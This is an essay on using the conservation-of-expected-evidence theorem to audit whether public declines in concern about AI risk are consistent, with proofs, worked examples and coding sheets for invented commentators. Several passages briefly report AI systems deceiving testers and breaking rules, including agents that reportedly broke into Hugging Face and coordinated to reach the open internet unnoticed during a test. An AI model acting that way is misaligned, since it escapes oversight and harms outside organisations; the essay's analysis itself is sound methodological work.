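# Conservation of Expected Evidence as a Test for Motivated Declines in Concern About AI

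## The principle and what it rules out

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory. It holds that a consistent person's belief today equals the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible observation tomorrow, weighted by how probable they now think each observation is. Such a person may expect to change their mind a good deal tomorrow, but they cannot expect to become, on average, more or less convinced than they are today.

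The theorem bears on concern about artificial intelligence because the evidence arrives as a series of reports. Researchers keep publishing accounts of AI systems that deceived a tester or broke a rule, and some people who found the early reports alarming find the later ones less so. They may have learned something. A person who took an early report as the first sign of a disaster can sensibly be less alarmed after years pass without one. They may instead have become habituated, meaning that their reaction weakened through repetition and not because of new information. Or they may have engaged in motivated reasoning, deciding to worry less because they wanted to, not because the evidence supported it, and finding their reasons afterwards. These cases look much the same to an onlooker, and whether the person ought to be less worried seems to depend on how dangerous AI really is, which people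 disagree about.

The theorem offers a way around part of that disagreement. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that an observer who doesn't know what the right belief is can still judge how a person's belief moves, because all rational changes of belief obey certain rules. For example, a rational person who gives something a 5% chance can become certain of it at most 5% of the time. If it happened more often, the person's average future belief would be above 5%, and they should have started with a higher estimate.

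### A worked case

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. Concern here means credence in one stated claim about harm from AI. Felt alarm and support for a policy are separate from concern, since someone can lie awake over a claim they give a 2% chance, or favor strict rules because they think a 2% chance is high enough to justify them.

Suppose an engineer has a 20% credence that a certain AI model has dangerous aims. On Friday her colleagues will run a test that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it will. If it does, her credence will go up to 40%; if it does not, her credence will go down to 13.3%. The 20% is her prior, the credence before the observation, and the 40% and the 13.3% are her two possible posteriors, the credences after it. The weighted average is

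25% × 40% + 75% × 13.3% = 10% + 10% = 20%,

which is where she started.

The two posteriors come from her views about how models behave. She thinks a model with dangerous aims would misbehave in this test 50% of the time, and a harmless model would do so 18.75% of the time, through confusion or a badly worded instruction. Misbehavior is therefore about 2.7 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This figure, 50% divided by 18.75%, is the likelihood ratio. To revise her credence by Bayes' rule, she multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 2.7 to 4, or 40%. Good behavior has a likelihood ratio of 50% divided by 81.25%, about 0.62, which lowers the odds to 0.62 to 4, or 13.3%.

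A likelihood ratio above 1 raises a credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. This shows informally why the average cannot drift. Any model, dangerous or harmless, must either misbehave or not on Friday, so the two chances add up to 100% for each kind. If dangerous models are more likely than harmless ones to misbehave, they are less likely to behave well by the same amount. Anyone who counts bad behavior as a reason to worry must therefore count good behavior as some reassurance.

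The engineer has a 25% chance of gaining 20 points of concern and a 75% chance of losing 6.7 points, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 5 points. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), by Martin Metodiev and colleagues, gives a more lopsided example. An analyst initially thinks it equally likely that a process succeeds exactly half the time or at some other, unknown rate. After five successes in a row, she has an 84% credence in the unknown rate. She gives a sixth success an 80% chance, and it would raise her credence to 90%. A failure, with a 20% chance, would lower it to 60%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly. So a person can be fairly sure which way the next observation will push a belief, as Abram Demski stresses in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), provided that the less likely push in the other direction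 would be proportionally larger.

### The proof

Write H for the claim and E for the observation that the model misbehaves. There are two ways for H to be true: H is true and the model misbehaves, or H is true and the model does not. The chances of the two add up to the chance of H:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

The chance that two things both hold is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the one, so

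P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

This equation is the full theorem for two outcomes. The left side is the prior, and the right side is the sum of the two posteriors, each multiplied by the probability of the observation that would produce it.

Nothing in the argument depends on there being two. Let an outcome set be a list of possible observations, o₁, o₂ and so on up to oₙ, of which exactly one will occur. Under Bayes' rule the posterior after outcome oᵢ is P(H) × P(oᵢ | H) / P(oᵢ). Metodiev and colleagues multiply each posterior by the chance of its outcome, P(oᵢ), which cancels the same term in the denominator, and then add up:

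Σ P(H | oᵢ) × P(oᵢ) = P(H) × Σ P(oᵢ | H) = P(H).

The last step holds because one of the outcomes has to occur if H is true, so their chances given H sum to 1. They also note that the balance holds however far ahead the person looks, whether over the next observation or the next hundred billion. It holds again after each update, because the posterior from one update is the prior for the next. For someone who follows AI incidents over several years, the theorem therefore constrains both their reaction to each report and the drift over all of them.

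Everything that follows rests on one corollary. Subtract the prior from each posterior, and the theorem becomes a statement about shifts:

Σ P(oᵢ) × [P(H | oᵢ) − P(H)] = 0.

Each bracket is the amount by which one outcome would move the credence. Suppose that no outcome in the set would raise it. Then no bracket is positive, and since chances are never negative, no term in the sum is positive either. The terms add up to zero, so each of them must be zero, which means that every outcome the person gives any chance must leave the credence unchanged. Therefore, if an outcome the person thinks possible would reduce their concern, some other outcome in the set must be able to increase it.

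The chances themselves have dropped out of this argument, apart from the assumption that they are above zero. An outsider seldom knows what probability a public figure gave to an event before it happened, and for the corollary the outsider does not need to know. (The corollary also works upside down, with "raise" and "lower" exchanged, and critics bring it against people whose concern about AI only ever rises.)

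The theorem allows a test result to move an estimate in either direction. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) include a converse: any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some source of evidence. Suppose a second engineer, also starting from 20%, would go down to 10% if the model misbehaved and up to 23.3% if it did not. These estimates average to his prior, since 25% × 10% plus 75% × 23.3% is about 20%. He may think that a model with dangerous aims would be careful to look good in a test, while a harmless one would make mistakes. One can dispute that view of how models behave, but his estimates are consistent.

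### Two checks for the same breach

Now suppose the first engineer tells her colleagues that a clean result would lower her concern to 13.3%, and that a bad result would lower it to 15%, because it would show that testing catches these things. Whatever probabilities she assigns to the two results, her expected credence is between 13.3% and 15%, below her present 20%. She therefore expects to be less concerned by Friday evening whatever the result. As LessWrong's entry on the theorem puts it, "Once you know your destination, you are already there." Either 20% is already too high by her own reasoning or at least one of the planned reactions is wrong, but she can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

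The first check is whether the person's concern would have fallen after every outcome in the set. This requires knowing, at least approximately, how the person would have reacted to each outcome, and such detailed records are rare.

The second check is whether the speaker allowed for any observation that would have raised concern. Take another colleague whose credence went from 20% to 13.3% after the clean result. He can name no result that would have pushed it above 20%. He says a bad result would have left him at 20%, since everybody knows that models misbehave in tests. He passes the first check because his credence would not fall on every outcome. Yet if he too gives misbehavior a 25% chance, his average is 25% × 20% + 75% × 13.3% = 15%, which is below his starting 20%, so he violates the principle just as the engineer does. Ignoring a bad result sounds much more reasonable than being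 reassured by it, but it is no more consistent if a good result would still lower his credence.

Both checks look for a sum of shifts that includes a fall in concern and no rise to offset it. In the first, the reactions are on record and can be added up. In the second, only one reaction is on record, and the question is whether any of the missing ones could have been a rise. The second check catches more cases but provides weaker evidence, because a person may have an alarming outcome clearly in mind and never have had occasion to mention it. It also applies only if concern has actually fallen. Someone whom no test result would worry or reassure may simply regard such tests as worthless, which is a consistent position.

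### Witch trials and fair games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, proposed the name in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The essay opens with Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and in 1631 anonymously published a book against the trials, the *Cautio Criminalis*. Spee objected to the trial procedure without denying that witches existed. In the extracts translated as *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, he follows an imaginary defendant, Gaia, through a trial. An evil life is strong evidence against her, and a good life is equally strong evidence because witches try to appear virtuous. If she is afraid in prison, her conscience is accusing her, and if she is calm, she has the boldness typical of witches. People who run away after hearing of a denunciation are guilty, and if they stay, the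 devil is holding them in place.

Each of these pairs fails the first check, with the sign reversed. An inquisitor who would be more suspicious after either answer should have been more suspicious before he asked, and he can learn nothing from the answer. Spee comes close to the second check when he asks how Gaia "can ever escape, no matter how innocent she may be", but he is asking about her death, since the court burns her whether she confesses or holds out. Executing everyone is monstrous, but it is a fixed policy rather than a belief, so it doesn't violate the theorem. The same is true of a person who would support or oppose a law on AI whatever the evidence was.

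Yudkowsky notes that Spee could see the trick because he sat with many of the accused and so saw every branch of the argument in use. An observer at a single trial hears only one branch, which can sound sensible. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before they run an experiment. Anyone auditing an AI commentator's public statements is usually in the position of the observer at a single trial. Only one of the possible events happens and the commentator reacts to it, so the auditor has to look for the other reactions in what the commentator said at other times.

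The mathematics is much older than the name. In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Metodiev and colleagues trace the idea through Paul Lévy and Jean Ville in the 1930s to Joseph Doob, who wrote in 1971 that "the game man plays with nature as he learns more and more is fair". A rational person's beliefs form a martingale because their expected change is always zero, though they often change a lot. Statisticians and philosophers had stated versions of this for belief well before 2007, among them Michael Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984. Yudkowsky turned it into a rule for testing ordinary arguments. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well changes in a language model's belief can be predicted from its initial belief, and treats such predictability as a sign that the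 model is entrenched in its opinion.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem applies to one person who uses their own probabilities for one fixed claim and one set of possible outcomes, and who updates by Bayes' rule. If any of these conditions fails, a pattern that looks like a violation may not be one.

The outcome set causes the most trouble in practice because it has to be complete. Suppose an analyst with a 20% prior divides Friday's possible results into three groups.

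| What the test shows | Chance | Posterior | Chance × posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehavior | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Minor misbehavior | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| No misbehavior | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |

The last column adds up to 20%, so the analyst is consistent. But a critic who lists only "minor misbehavior" and "no misbehavior" will see concern fall whether the model misbehaves or not, and will wrongly report a violation. The analyst had feared a severe result, so a minor one was a relief. Demski adds that the set of possible outcomes must include observing nothing. A reader whose concern would rise on news of an incident should therefore lower it, perhaps only slightly, in a week without such news.

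The probabilities must be those of the person under examination. They can be absurd and still satisfy the theorem. If a critic thinks misbehavior has a 50% chance and uses that figure instead of the engineer's 25%, the engineer's average comes out at 26.7%, and she seems to violate the theorem when the two of them merely disagree. This requirement matters for exact calculations but much less for the corollary, which requires only the direction of each reaction and the assumption that the person thought each outcome possible.

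Metodiev and colleagues prove that Bayes' rule is the only way of revising beliefs that keeps the expected posterior equal to the prior for every possible event, leaving aside events of probability zero, though they acknowledge that the rule is also among their assumptions. People depart from the rule for innocent reasons, such as forgetting things or reading a report that makes them think of an explanation that had never occurred to them. In the latter case, their original list of possibilities was incomplete, and the theorem offers little guidance on how a credence should change when the list grows.

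The principle applies to one person's credence in one fixed claim. A change in the tone of a newspaper or political party therefore doesn't show a breach, since one writer may find the bad news reassuring and a different writer the good news. Even with a single speaker, keeping the claim fixed is harder than it sounds. Someone who worried two years ago that AI would help people build weapons, and who now calls the technology overrated, has answered two different questions, and comparing the answers won't show whether either credence has moved.

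## Turning public statements into claims that can be tested

Public figures rarely state a credence, and hardly any state one twice in the same words. Before running either check on a commentator, an auditor has to decide which claim the commentator was making, find what else they said about it, and record everything so that a stranger could redo the work. The five steps are choosing a claim, choosing a speaker, collecting the record, coding it, and dealing with vague words and gaps. It helps to finish each step before starting the next, because an auditor who has already read the quotations can easily, and unintentionally, pick the claim on which the speaker looks worst.

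### Choosing the claim

A claim about an AI "catastrophe" can be tested only if it gives a date and a threshold for what counts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study whose experts gave a 10% chance of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, if nobody introduces more safeguards. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on a long-running survey of AI researchers, gives a median of 10% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but no date. Someone who gave 62% for the first outcome in spring and 10% for extinction in autumn may not have changed their mind. The shorthand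 "p(doom)", meaning the probability of an AI disaster, doesn't specify the outcome or the date, and the forum post *stop talking about p doom* complains that people who use it often misunderstand each other.

The date should be a calendar year. "Within the next decade" runs to 2034 if a speaker said it in 2024 and to 2036 if they said it in 2026, so the phrase can refer to two different deadlines. The claim should also state its conditions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a standard question about extinction but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. In one scenario in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study that NDTV describes, governments and organizations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against the risks. A speaker who comes to expect strict regulation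 might lower an unconditional estimate without changing one that assumes companies proceed largely unimpeded.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes in substance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a survey in which two descriptions of highly capable AI produced median arrival dates more than 69 years apart.

A single incident can push one person's answers in several directions. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test without the knowledge of the researchers running it, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI and the research group METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Here is how an invented newsletter writer called Odell might have reacted.

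| What Odell might report | Before | After | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents had aims that nobody gave them | 20% | 45% | Hundreds of them coordinated |
| The next such incident harms an outside organization before anyone stops it | 20% | 40% | The researchers did not notice this one |
| AI kills at least a million people before the end of 2100 | 10% | 7% | An early scare will bring rules sooner |
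| Felt alarm | Mild | Strong | He slept badly |
| Support for licensing large training runs | Yes | Yes | He thinks 7% is quite enough to justify it |

Odell is now more concerned about the agents and the next incident, and less concerned about a million deaths. His reasons are debatable, particularly the one about rules, but these answers do not contradict each other. They could be inconsistent only if one claim implied another. For example, he could not consistently give 7% to a million deaths before 2100 and 9% to a million deaths before 2050, since a million deaths before 2050 would also be a million deaths before 2100.

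It's safer to word every claim so that a higher credence means more danger. If the second row had read "developers will contain the next incident", Odell's credence in it would have fallen as his worry rose, and a careless coder would have recorded that drop as a decline in concern.

Alarm and policy support have their own rows because we can't infer a person's credence from either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports an earlier round of the survey that Portfolio covers, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, although the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%.

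### Choosing the speaker

Conservation of expected evidence applies to one person at a time, so a group's average credence can violate it even when each member's credences are consistent. Suppose two researchers each think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the model is about to be tested. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that it will misbehave. She would find misbehavior reassuring because she expects a dangerous model to hide, so her credence would fall to 2% if the model misbehaved and rise to 22% if it behaved. The second thinks nearly every model misbehaves in tests, so he puts the chance of misbehavior at 90%. His credence would rise to 22% if the model misbehaved and fall to 2% if it behaved. Both are consistent, since 10% × 2% + 90% × 22% = 20%, but their average credence would fall from 20% to 12% whatever the result.

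Now suppose a journalist reports the average of the two as the view of "the field". If the model misbehaves, the credences are 2% and 22%, and if it behaves, they are 22% and 2%. The field's average concern therefore falls from 20% to 12% whatever happens on Friday, which looks like a clear failure of the first check.

This happens because the researchers disagree about Friday's likely result. The one who is surprised changes their estimate a lot, the other barely changes theirs, and both possible surprises happen to be good news. If they had agreed on the chances of each result, their average would have obeyed the theorem too. In practice, the pooling error is often cruder and consists of quoting two different people without averaging anything.

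A small poll by Kestin and Soares shows how a rising average can hide people whose estimates fell. They polled the audience of a public talk at Harvard before and after Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, made his case. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimated chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew little about the topic, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. Two people are far too few to show that experts in general found the talk reassuring, and Kestin and Soares do not claim that they did.

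They also left out the 40 people who answered only beforehand and the 24 who answered only afterwards, because a change in who answered could have looked like a change of mind. Large surveys usually can't do this. Portfolio reports that the median for extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% in the 2023 round to 10% in the December 2024 round, but each round invited a new list of authors. Only 10% of those invited responded in 2024, compared with 15% the year before, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The doubling may show that researchers became more worried, but it can't show that any particular researcher did.

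Group answers can break even simpler rules than the theorem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% to AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, while 661 others gave a median of 10% to human inability to control AI causing it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so a person who gave both answers would have contradicted themselves. But the answers came from different people, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves.

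The speaker in an audit should therefore be a named individual. A company can count as a speaker for documents it issues as its own position, though with less confidence, because different people may have written the 2025 and 2026 versions. Groups such as "the labs", "safety people" and "the skeptics" can't be speakers.

### Collecting the record

The auditor next chooses a period, ideally with start and end dates unrelated to the incident that aroused suspicion, and gathers everything the speaker said about the claim in that time. Sources include interviews, posts, newsletters, and testimony to legislatures. For a company, they also include system cards, which are the reports developers publish about a model's tests and risks, and safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do if its models become dangerous. Most surveys are less useful because they are anonymous, so answers can't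 be matched to a person unless that person has published their own.

A few striking quotations are not enough, even if all of them are genuine. Reporters ask people for comment after dramatic events and print the most vivid sentence, so the quotations in circulation overrepresent strong reactions. They underrepresent duller remarks, such as a speaker saying 50 minutes into a podcast that a bad result would have worried them more. For the second check, that remark may be the most important item in the file.

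The wording of a claim should come from the original statement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a list of estimates of the chance of human extinction from losing control of AI. The list gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with a note that he includes deliberate misuse. In the interview behind that entry, he gave the range for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. If he later gave 5% for extinction alone, an auditor working from the list would report a sharp drop in his concern, even though the two estimates are for different outcomes.

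Web pages change, so the auditor should save a copy of each one with the date of capture and look for earlier copies in a public archive. If a sentence was in a framework in January but gone by June, its presence and its later absence are two observations. The current page gives the auditor only the absence, which is usually less interesting.

It also helps to separately list the events the speaker might have reacted to, using sources other than the speaker. Otherwise, the auditor will only know about the incidents the speaker chose to discuss.

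### The coding sheet

Each statement gets a row that records the date, the exact words, the claim it concerns, the direction and size of any change, the reason the speaker gave, and any outcomes the speaker said in advance would change their mind. Here is part of a sheet for Odell in 2026, with real events and invented remarks.

| Date and place | Exact words | Claim | Direction and size | Reason given | Outcomes named beforehand |
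|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March, newsletter | "Call it one in ten that AI kills a million people this century." | Million deaths by 2100 | Starting point, 10% | None | None |
| 19 May, podcast | "If a lab hid an escape for months, I'd go to one in five." | Probably million deaths by 2100 | No change yet | Secrecy would leave no time to respond | Hidden escape: up to 20% |
| 2 August, post | "The Hugging Face thing cost me a night's sleep." | None (felt alarm) | Up | None | None |
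| 9 August, newsletter | "Those agents wanted something nobody asked them to want." | Unintended aims | Up, size unknown | The agents coordinated | None |
| August, after other developers disclosed similar breaches | No statement found | Unknown | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 6 September, testimony | "The long-run danger is low, and lower than I thought in spring." | Probably million deaths by 2100 | Down, from 10% to "low" | The scare came early and in public | None |
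| 21 September, interview | "We should still license the big training runs." | None (policy) | None | None | None |

Two of the rows are marked "probably" because Odell did not say which claim he meant. He may have meant extinction by "the long-run danger", in which case the September row can't be compared with the March row. The auditor should run the checks with and without the doubtful rows. If the result changes, it depends on a guess about what Odell meant and is weak evidence.

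The May row is the most useful on the sheet because Odell named an outcome that would raise his concern, and did so before the event. If he had first said this in September, when everyone knew that the escape had become public quickly, it would count for far less, because by then saying it carried no risk for him. The reasons column holds only what the speaker said. A coder who suspects that Odell has taken a consulting job with an AI company should record that suspicion in a separate file.

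### Vague words, second coders and silence

The word "low" in Odell's testimony might mean 1% or 15%. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem by printing words next to ranges, such as "unlikely" beside 5–20% and "possible but unlikely" beside 20–40%, so respondents could see what they were choosing. Witnesses before a committee have no such key. If the speaker has used the word alongside a number elsewhere, that is the best guide to what they meant. Otherwise the auditor can set a wide range before reading the record, perhaps 0–20% for "low", and apply it to everyone.

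That range for "low" includes the 10% Odell gave in March, so the word alone doesn't show that his estimate fell, while "lower than I thought in spring" does. Comparisons like this are generally more useful than ratings because both checks depend mostly on which way the speaker moved.

No coding key can reliably convert some statements into probabilities. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, which one sensible coder could put at 3% and another at 40%. NDTV quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, as saying that a 10% estimate "doesn't seem unreasonable to me", so he accepts the figure without quite adopting it as his own. In company documents, "high" often describes a model's capability rather than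 the probability of harm.

Where a speaker gave a figure, the sheet should keep it as stated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* changed answers such as "<20" to 20 when cleaning its data. That does little harm to a median taken over a thousand people, but in an audit of one person it treats an upper limit as an estimate. Someone who said "under 20%" in January and "about 12%" in June would seem to have become less concerned, when their view may not have changed at all. Converting exact figures into ranges can hide real changes or exaggerate small ones. On the Harvard scale, a move from 6% to 19% disappears because both figures fall in the same range, while a move from 19% to 21% becomes a jump from 12.5% to 30% if the analyst replaces each range with its midpoint.

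Two people should code the statements separately. It helps to shuffle the statements and hide their dates so that neither coder knows which ones followed an incident, though the content of some, like the post about Hugging Face, will reveal this anyway. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose the coders agree on 32 of 40 statements, or 80%, and would have agreed on 35% by chance given how often each of them uses each code. Kappa is then (80 − 35) / (100 − 35), or about 0.69, which would be respectable on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The auditor should also report whether the verdict is the same under both coders' readings of the eight disputed statements.

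A commentator's silence about an event is missing data and shouldn't be entered as "no change". Odell said nothing when other developers disclosed similar breaches, but he may have been on holiday, or been alarmed and said so only to friends. He can update on a week without incidents, but an outsider learns almost nothing about his credence from a week in which he doesn't post. Worse, silence may not be random. If a commentator tends to write only when an incident strikes them as overblown, their public record will consist mostly of reassurance even if their private reactions balance perfectly.

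An explicit refusal to estimate should have its own code. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a newspaper survey that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Some thought the risk was low, three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, and a third group said nobody knows enough to answer. Entering 50% for that last group, on the theory that ignorance means even odds, would attribute considerable concern to people who hadn't expressed it, while entering zero would understate their concern.

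### The dispute over single numbers

Some critics think the professors were wrong to answer. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a good record on similar questions, and that none of these exists for extinction by AI. Nothing comparable has happened before, and there are no smaller events to extrapolate from, as astronomers do when they estimate the odds of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small ones. Being good at forecasting elections is little evidence of being good at predicting human extinction. The essay cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions.

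Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that no outcome could show an estimate of 30% to be mistaken, because if all goes well the forecaster can say they gave that a 70% chance. The essay says the view of probability behind these estimates requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another.

These are strong objections to basing policy on the numbers. They do much less damage to an audit of consistency.

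 Odell's 10% may be a poor guide to the future and still be a good record of what he claimed to believe in March.

The criticism is right that small changes in people's numbers mean nothing if the numbers are half-invented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came when the question included examples of low-probability events. An auditor should therefore compare figures only when the speaker gave them in answer to similar questions, and should decide in advance how small a change to ignore.

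Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects to single numbers for another reason. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Going by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star might reasonably be 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only one star among the six sides, and it allows as many as four. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim. The Plausibility, 4/6, is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim, and the gap between the two is ignorance.

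Lohn proposes that experts split their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability of catastrophe is then C / (C + N). With the parts written as [C, N, I], an estimate of 25% could come from an expert who thinks they know everything relevant, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who knows almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Lohn shows that a skeptical group at 0.1% and a worried group at 25% could have the same C, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. He doubts that this was true of the two real groups he discusses, because their stated arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

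This matters for an audit because a speaker's probability can fall even as they see more evidence of danger. Suppose Odell goes from [0.05, 0.05, 0.9] to [0.1, 0.4, 0.5]. His certainty of catastrophe has doubled, but his probability has dropped from 50% to 20% because he has learned even more that points the other way. He could tell one interviewer that the evidence of danger is stronger than ever and another that he worries less without contradicting himself. Lohn recommends still asking for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Both questions would fit on the coding sheet. Lohn admits that these figures are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, that people have had less practice with them, and that the rules for combining them can produce strange results.

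Conservation of expected evidence can fail under Dempster's rule, a standard way of updating Belief and Plausibility. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) discusses three condemned prisoners, one of whom, chosen at random, will be pardoned. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. A's chance of living starts at 1/3, and under Dempster's rule it rises to 1/2 whether the guard names B or C. A therefore knows before he asks that the answer will make him more hopeful, just as Spee's inquisitors knew that they would become more suspicious.

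Gong and Meng trace the error to two incompatible assumptions. To reach 1/2 on hearing "B", A must suppose that the guard always names B when he has a choice, and to reach 1/2 on hearing "C", that he always names C. They call the result a sure loss, because someone who reasons this way will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Before asking, A thinks he has a 2/3 chance of dying, so he'll pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he dies. Afterwards he'll pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he lives. He has then spent $1.05 and will collect $1 whether he lives or dies.

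A speaker therefore can't justify becoming less concerned on every outcome by saying that they think in terms of Belief and Plausibility. Ranges are easier to defend. The generalized Bayes rule treats a range as a set of credences and updates each one by Bayes' rule. On hearing either name, A's 1/3 then widens to anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the guard's unknown habits. It is awkward that A becomes less certain whichever name he hears, but the new range extends both below and above 1/3, so his hopes haven't simply risen. Similarly, a commentator who moves from "10%" to "anywhere between 0 and 50%" hasn't become less concerned, and the sheet should record a wider range, not a fall.

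Under this rule the theorem still holds for every credence in the range, including the highest, so at least one outcome must leave the top of the range where it is or raise it. If Odell says 5–15% today and would say 3–12% after every possible test result, he fails the first check, just as he would with a single number that fell after every result.

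## Checking whether concern falls whatever the AI does

Marsh, an invented columnist, has a 20% credence that AI will kill at least a million people before the end of 2100. A developer is about to publish the results of a safety test. Marsh writes that he will lower his credence to 15% if the model behaved well, because the safeguards evidently work, and to 18% if it misbehaved, because the developer evidently catches problems before release. He fails the first check, like the engineer who planned to be reassured by either result of Friday's test.

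Marsh can fix this by lowering his credence now. If he lowers it to 16%, good behavior will still reassure him a little, but misbehavior will raise his credence to 18%. He can still expect each result to leave him at the same credence as before, but he can no longer call both results reassuring.

The failure is clear because both reactions concern the same claim, start from the same 20%, and cover everything Marsh thinks the developer could report. Public records seldom meet all three conditions. More often, a columnist is reassured in March when one model behaves well, and again in June when another misbehaves. An auditor who concludes from these two columns that the columnist failed the test is assuming that each event had only two possible outcomes.

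### Two reassuring outcomes out of three

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's models are dangerous. Each year she gives the models one of three grades, based on the worst thing they do: no misbehavior, minor misbehavior (such as cheating on a coding exercise) or serious misbehavior (such as breaking out of a test and attacking another company). She thinks the chances of these grades are 10%, 30% and 60% if the models are dangerous, and 40%, 50% and 10% if they are not.

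| Worst behavior in the year | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Overall chance | Posterior | Overall chance × posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 34% | 5.9% | 2% |
| Minor | 30% | 50% | 46% | 13.0% | 6% |
| Serious | 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 12% |

For example, the overall chance of minor misbehavior is 20% × 30% + 80% × 50%, or 46%. Dangerous models account for 6 of those 46 points, so the posterior is 6/46, or 13.0%. The last column adds up to 20%, which is her prior.

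Two of the three outcomes would reassure her, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that one of them will happen. She is still doing nothing wrong, because a serious incident would triple her credence.

Her position depends on her view that harmless models are more likely to show minor misbehavior (50%) than dangerous ones (30%), because dangerous models would usually do something worse. Someone else might see small deceptions as early signs of large ones and reverse the two figures, and minor misbehavior would then raise their concern. The first check can't settle this disagreement about AI.

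Grouping the outcomes differently can make her look even worse. She gives misbehavior of any kind a 66% chance, and learning only that some had occurred would raise her credence to 18/66, or about 27%. But about 70% of the misbehavior she expects is minor, and she would find minor misbehavior reassuring. So she could honestly say in January that misbehavior would make her more worried, and in December that the year's misbehavior had made her less worried.

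But the same flexibility can hide a real failure. A speaker who grades incidents only after they happen never has to count one as serious. For example, one person could call the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 serious because hundreds of agents coordinated to get out of a test, while another, who has mass deaths in mind, could call it minor. A speaker who demotes every incident is left with two outcomes in practice, both reassuring, and never has to keep the promise to go to 60% after a serious one. The auditor should therefore check whether and where the speaker drew a line beforehand. If the speaker never drew one, a coder who hasn't seen the speaker's reactions can grade the incidents, preferably by something observable, such as harm to people outside the company.

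### Solving for the missing outcome

Speakers often describe the outcomes that would reassure them and leave out the one that wouldn't. If they have given rough probabilities for the outcomes, an auditor can work out how much the omitted one would have to raise their concern.

Take a podcaster with a 20% credence. Good behavior, to which he gives a 60% chance, would take him to 17%. Minor misbehavior, with a 35% chance, would take him to 18%. He says nothing about serious misbehavior, which has the remaining 5%. The first two outcomes contribute

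60% × 17% + 35% × 18% = 10.2% + 6.3% = 16.5%

to the average. The other 3.5 points must come from an outcome with a 5% chance, so serious misbehavior must take him to 3.5/5, or 70%. In general,

missing posterior = (prior − sum of chance × posterior for the stated outcomes) / chance of the missing outcome.

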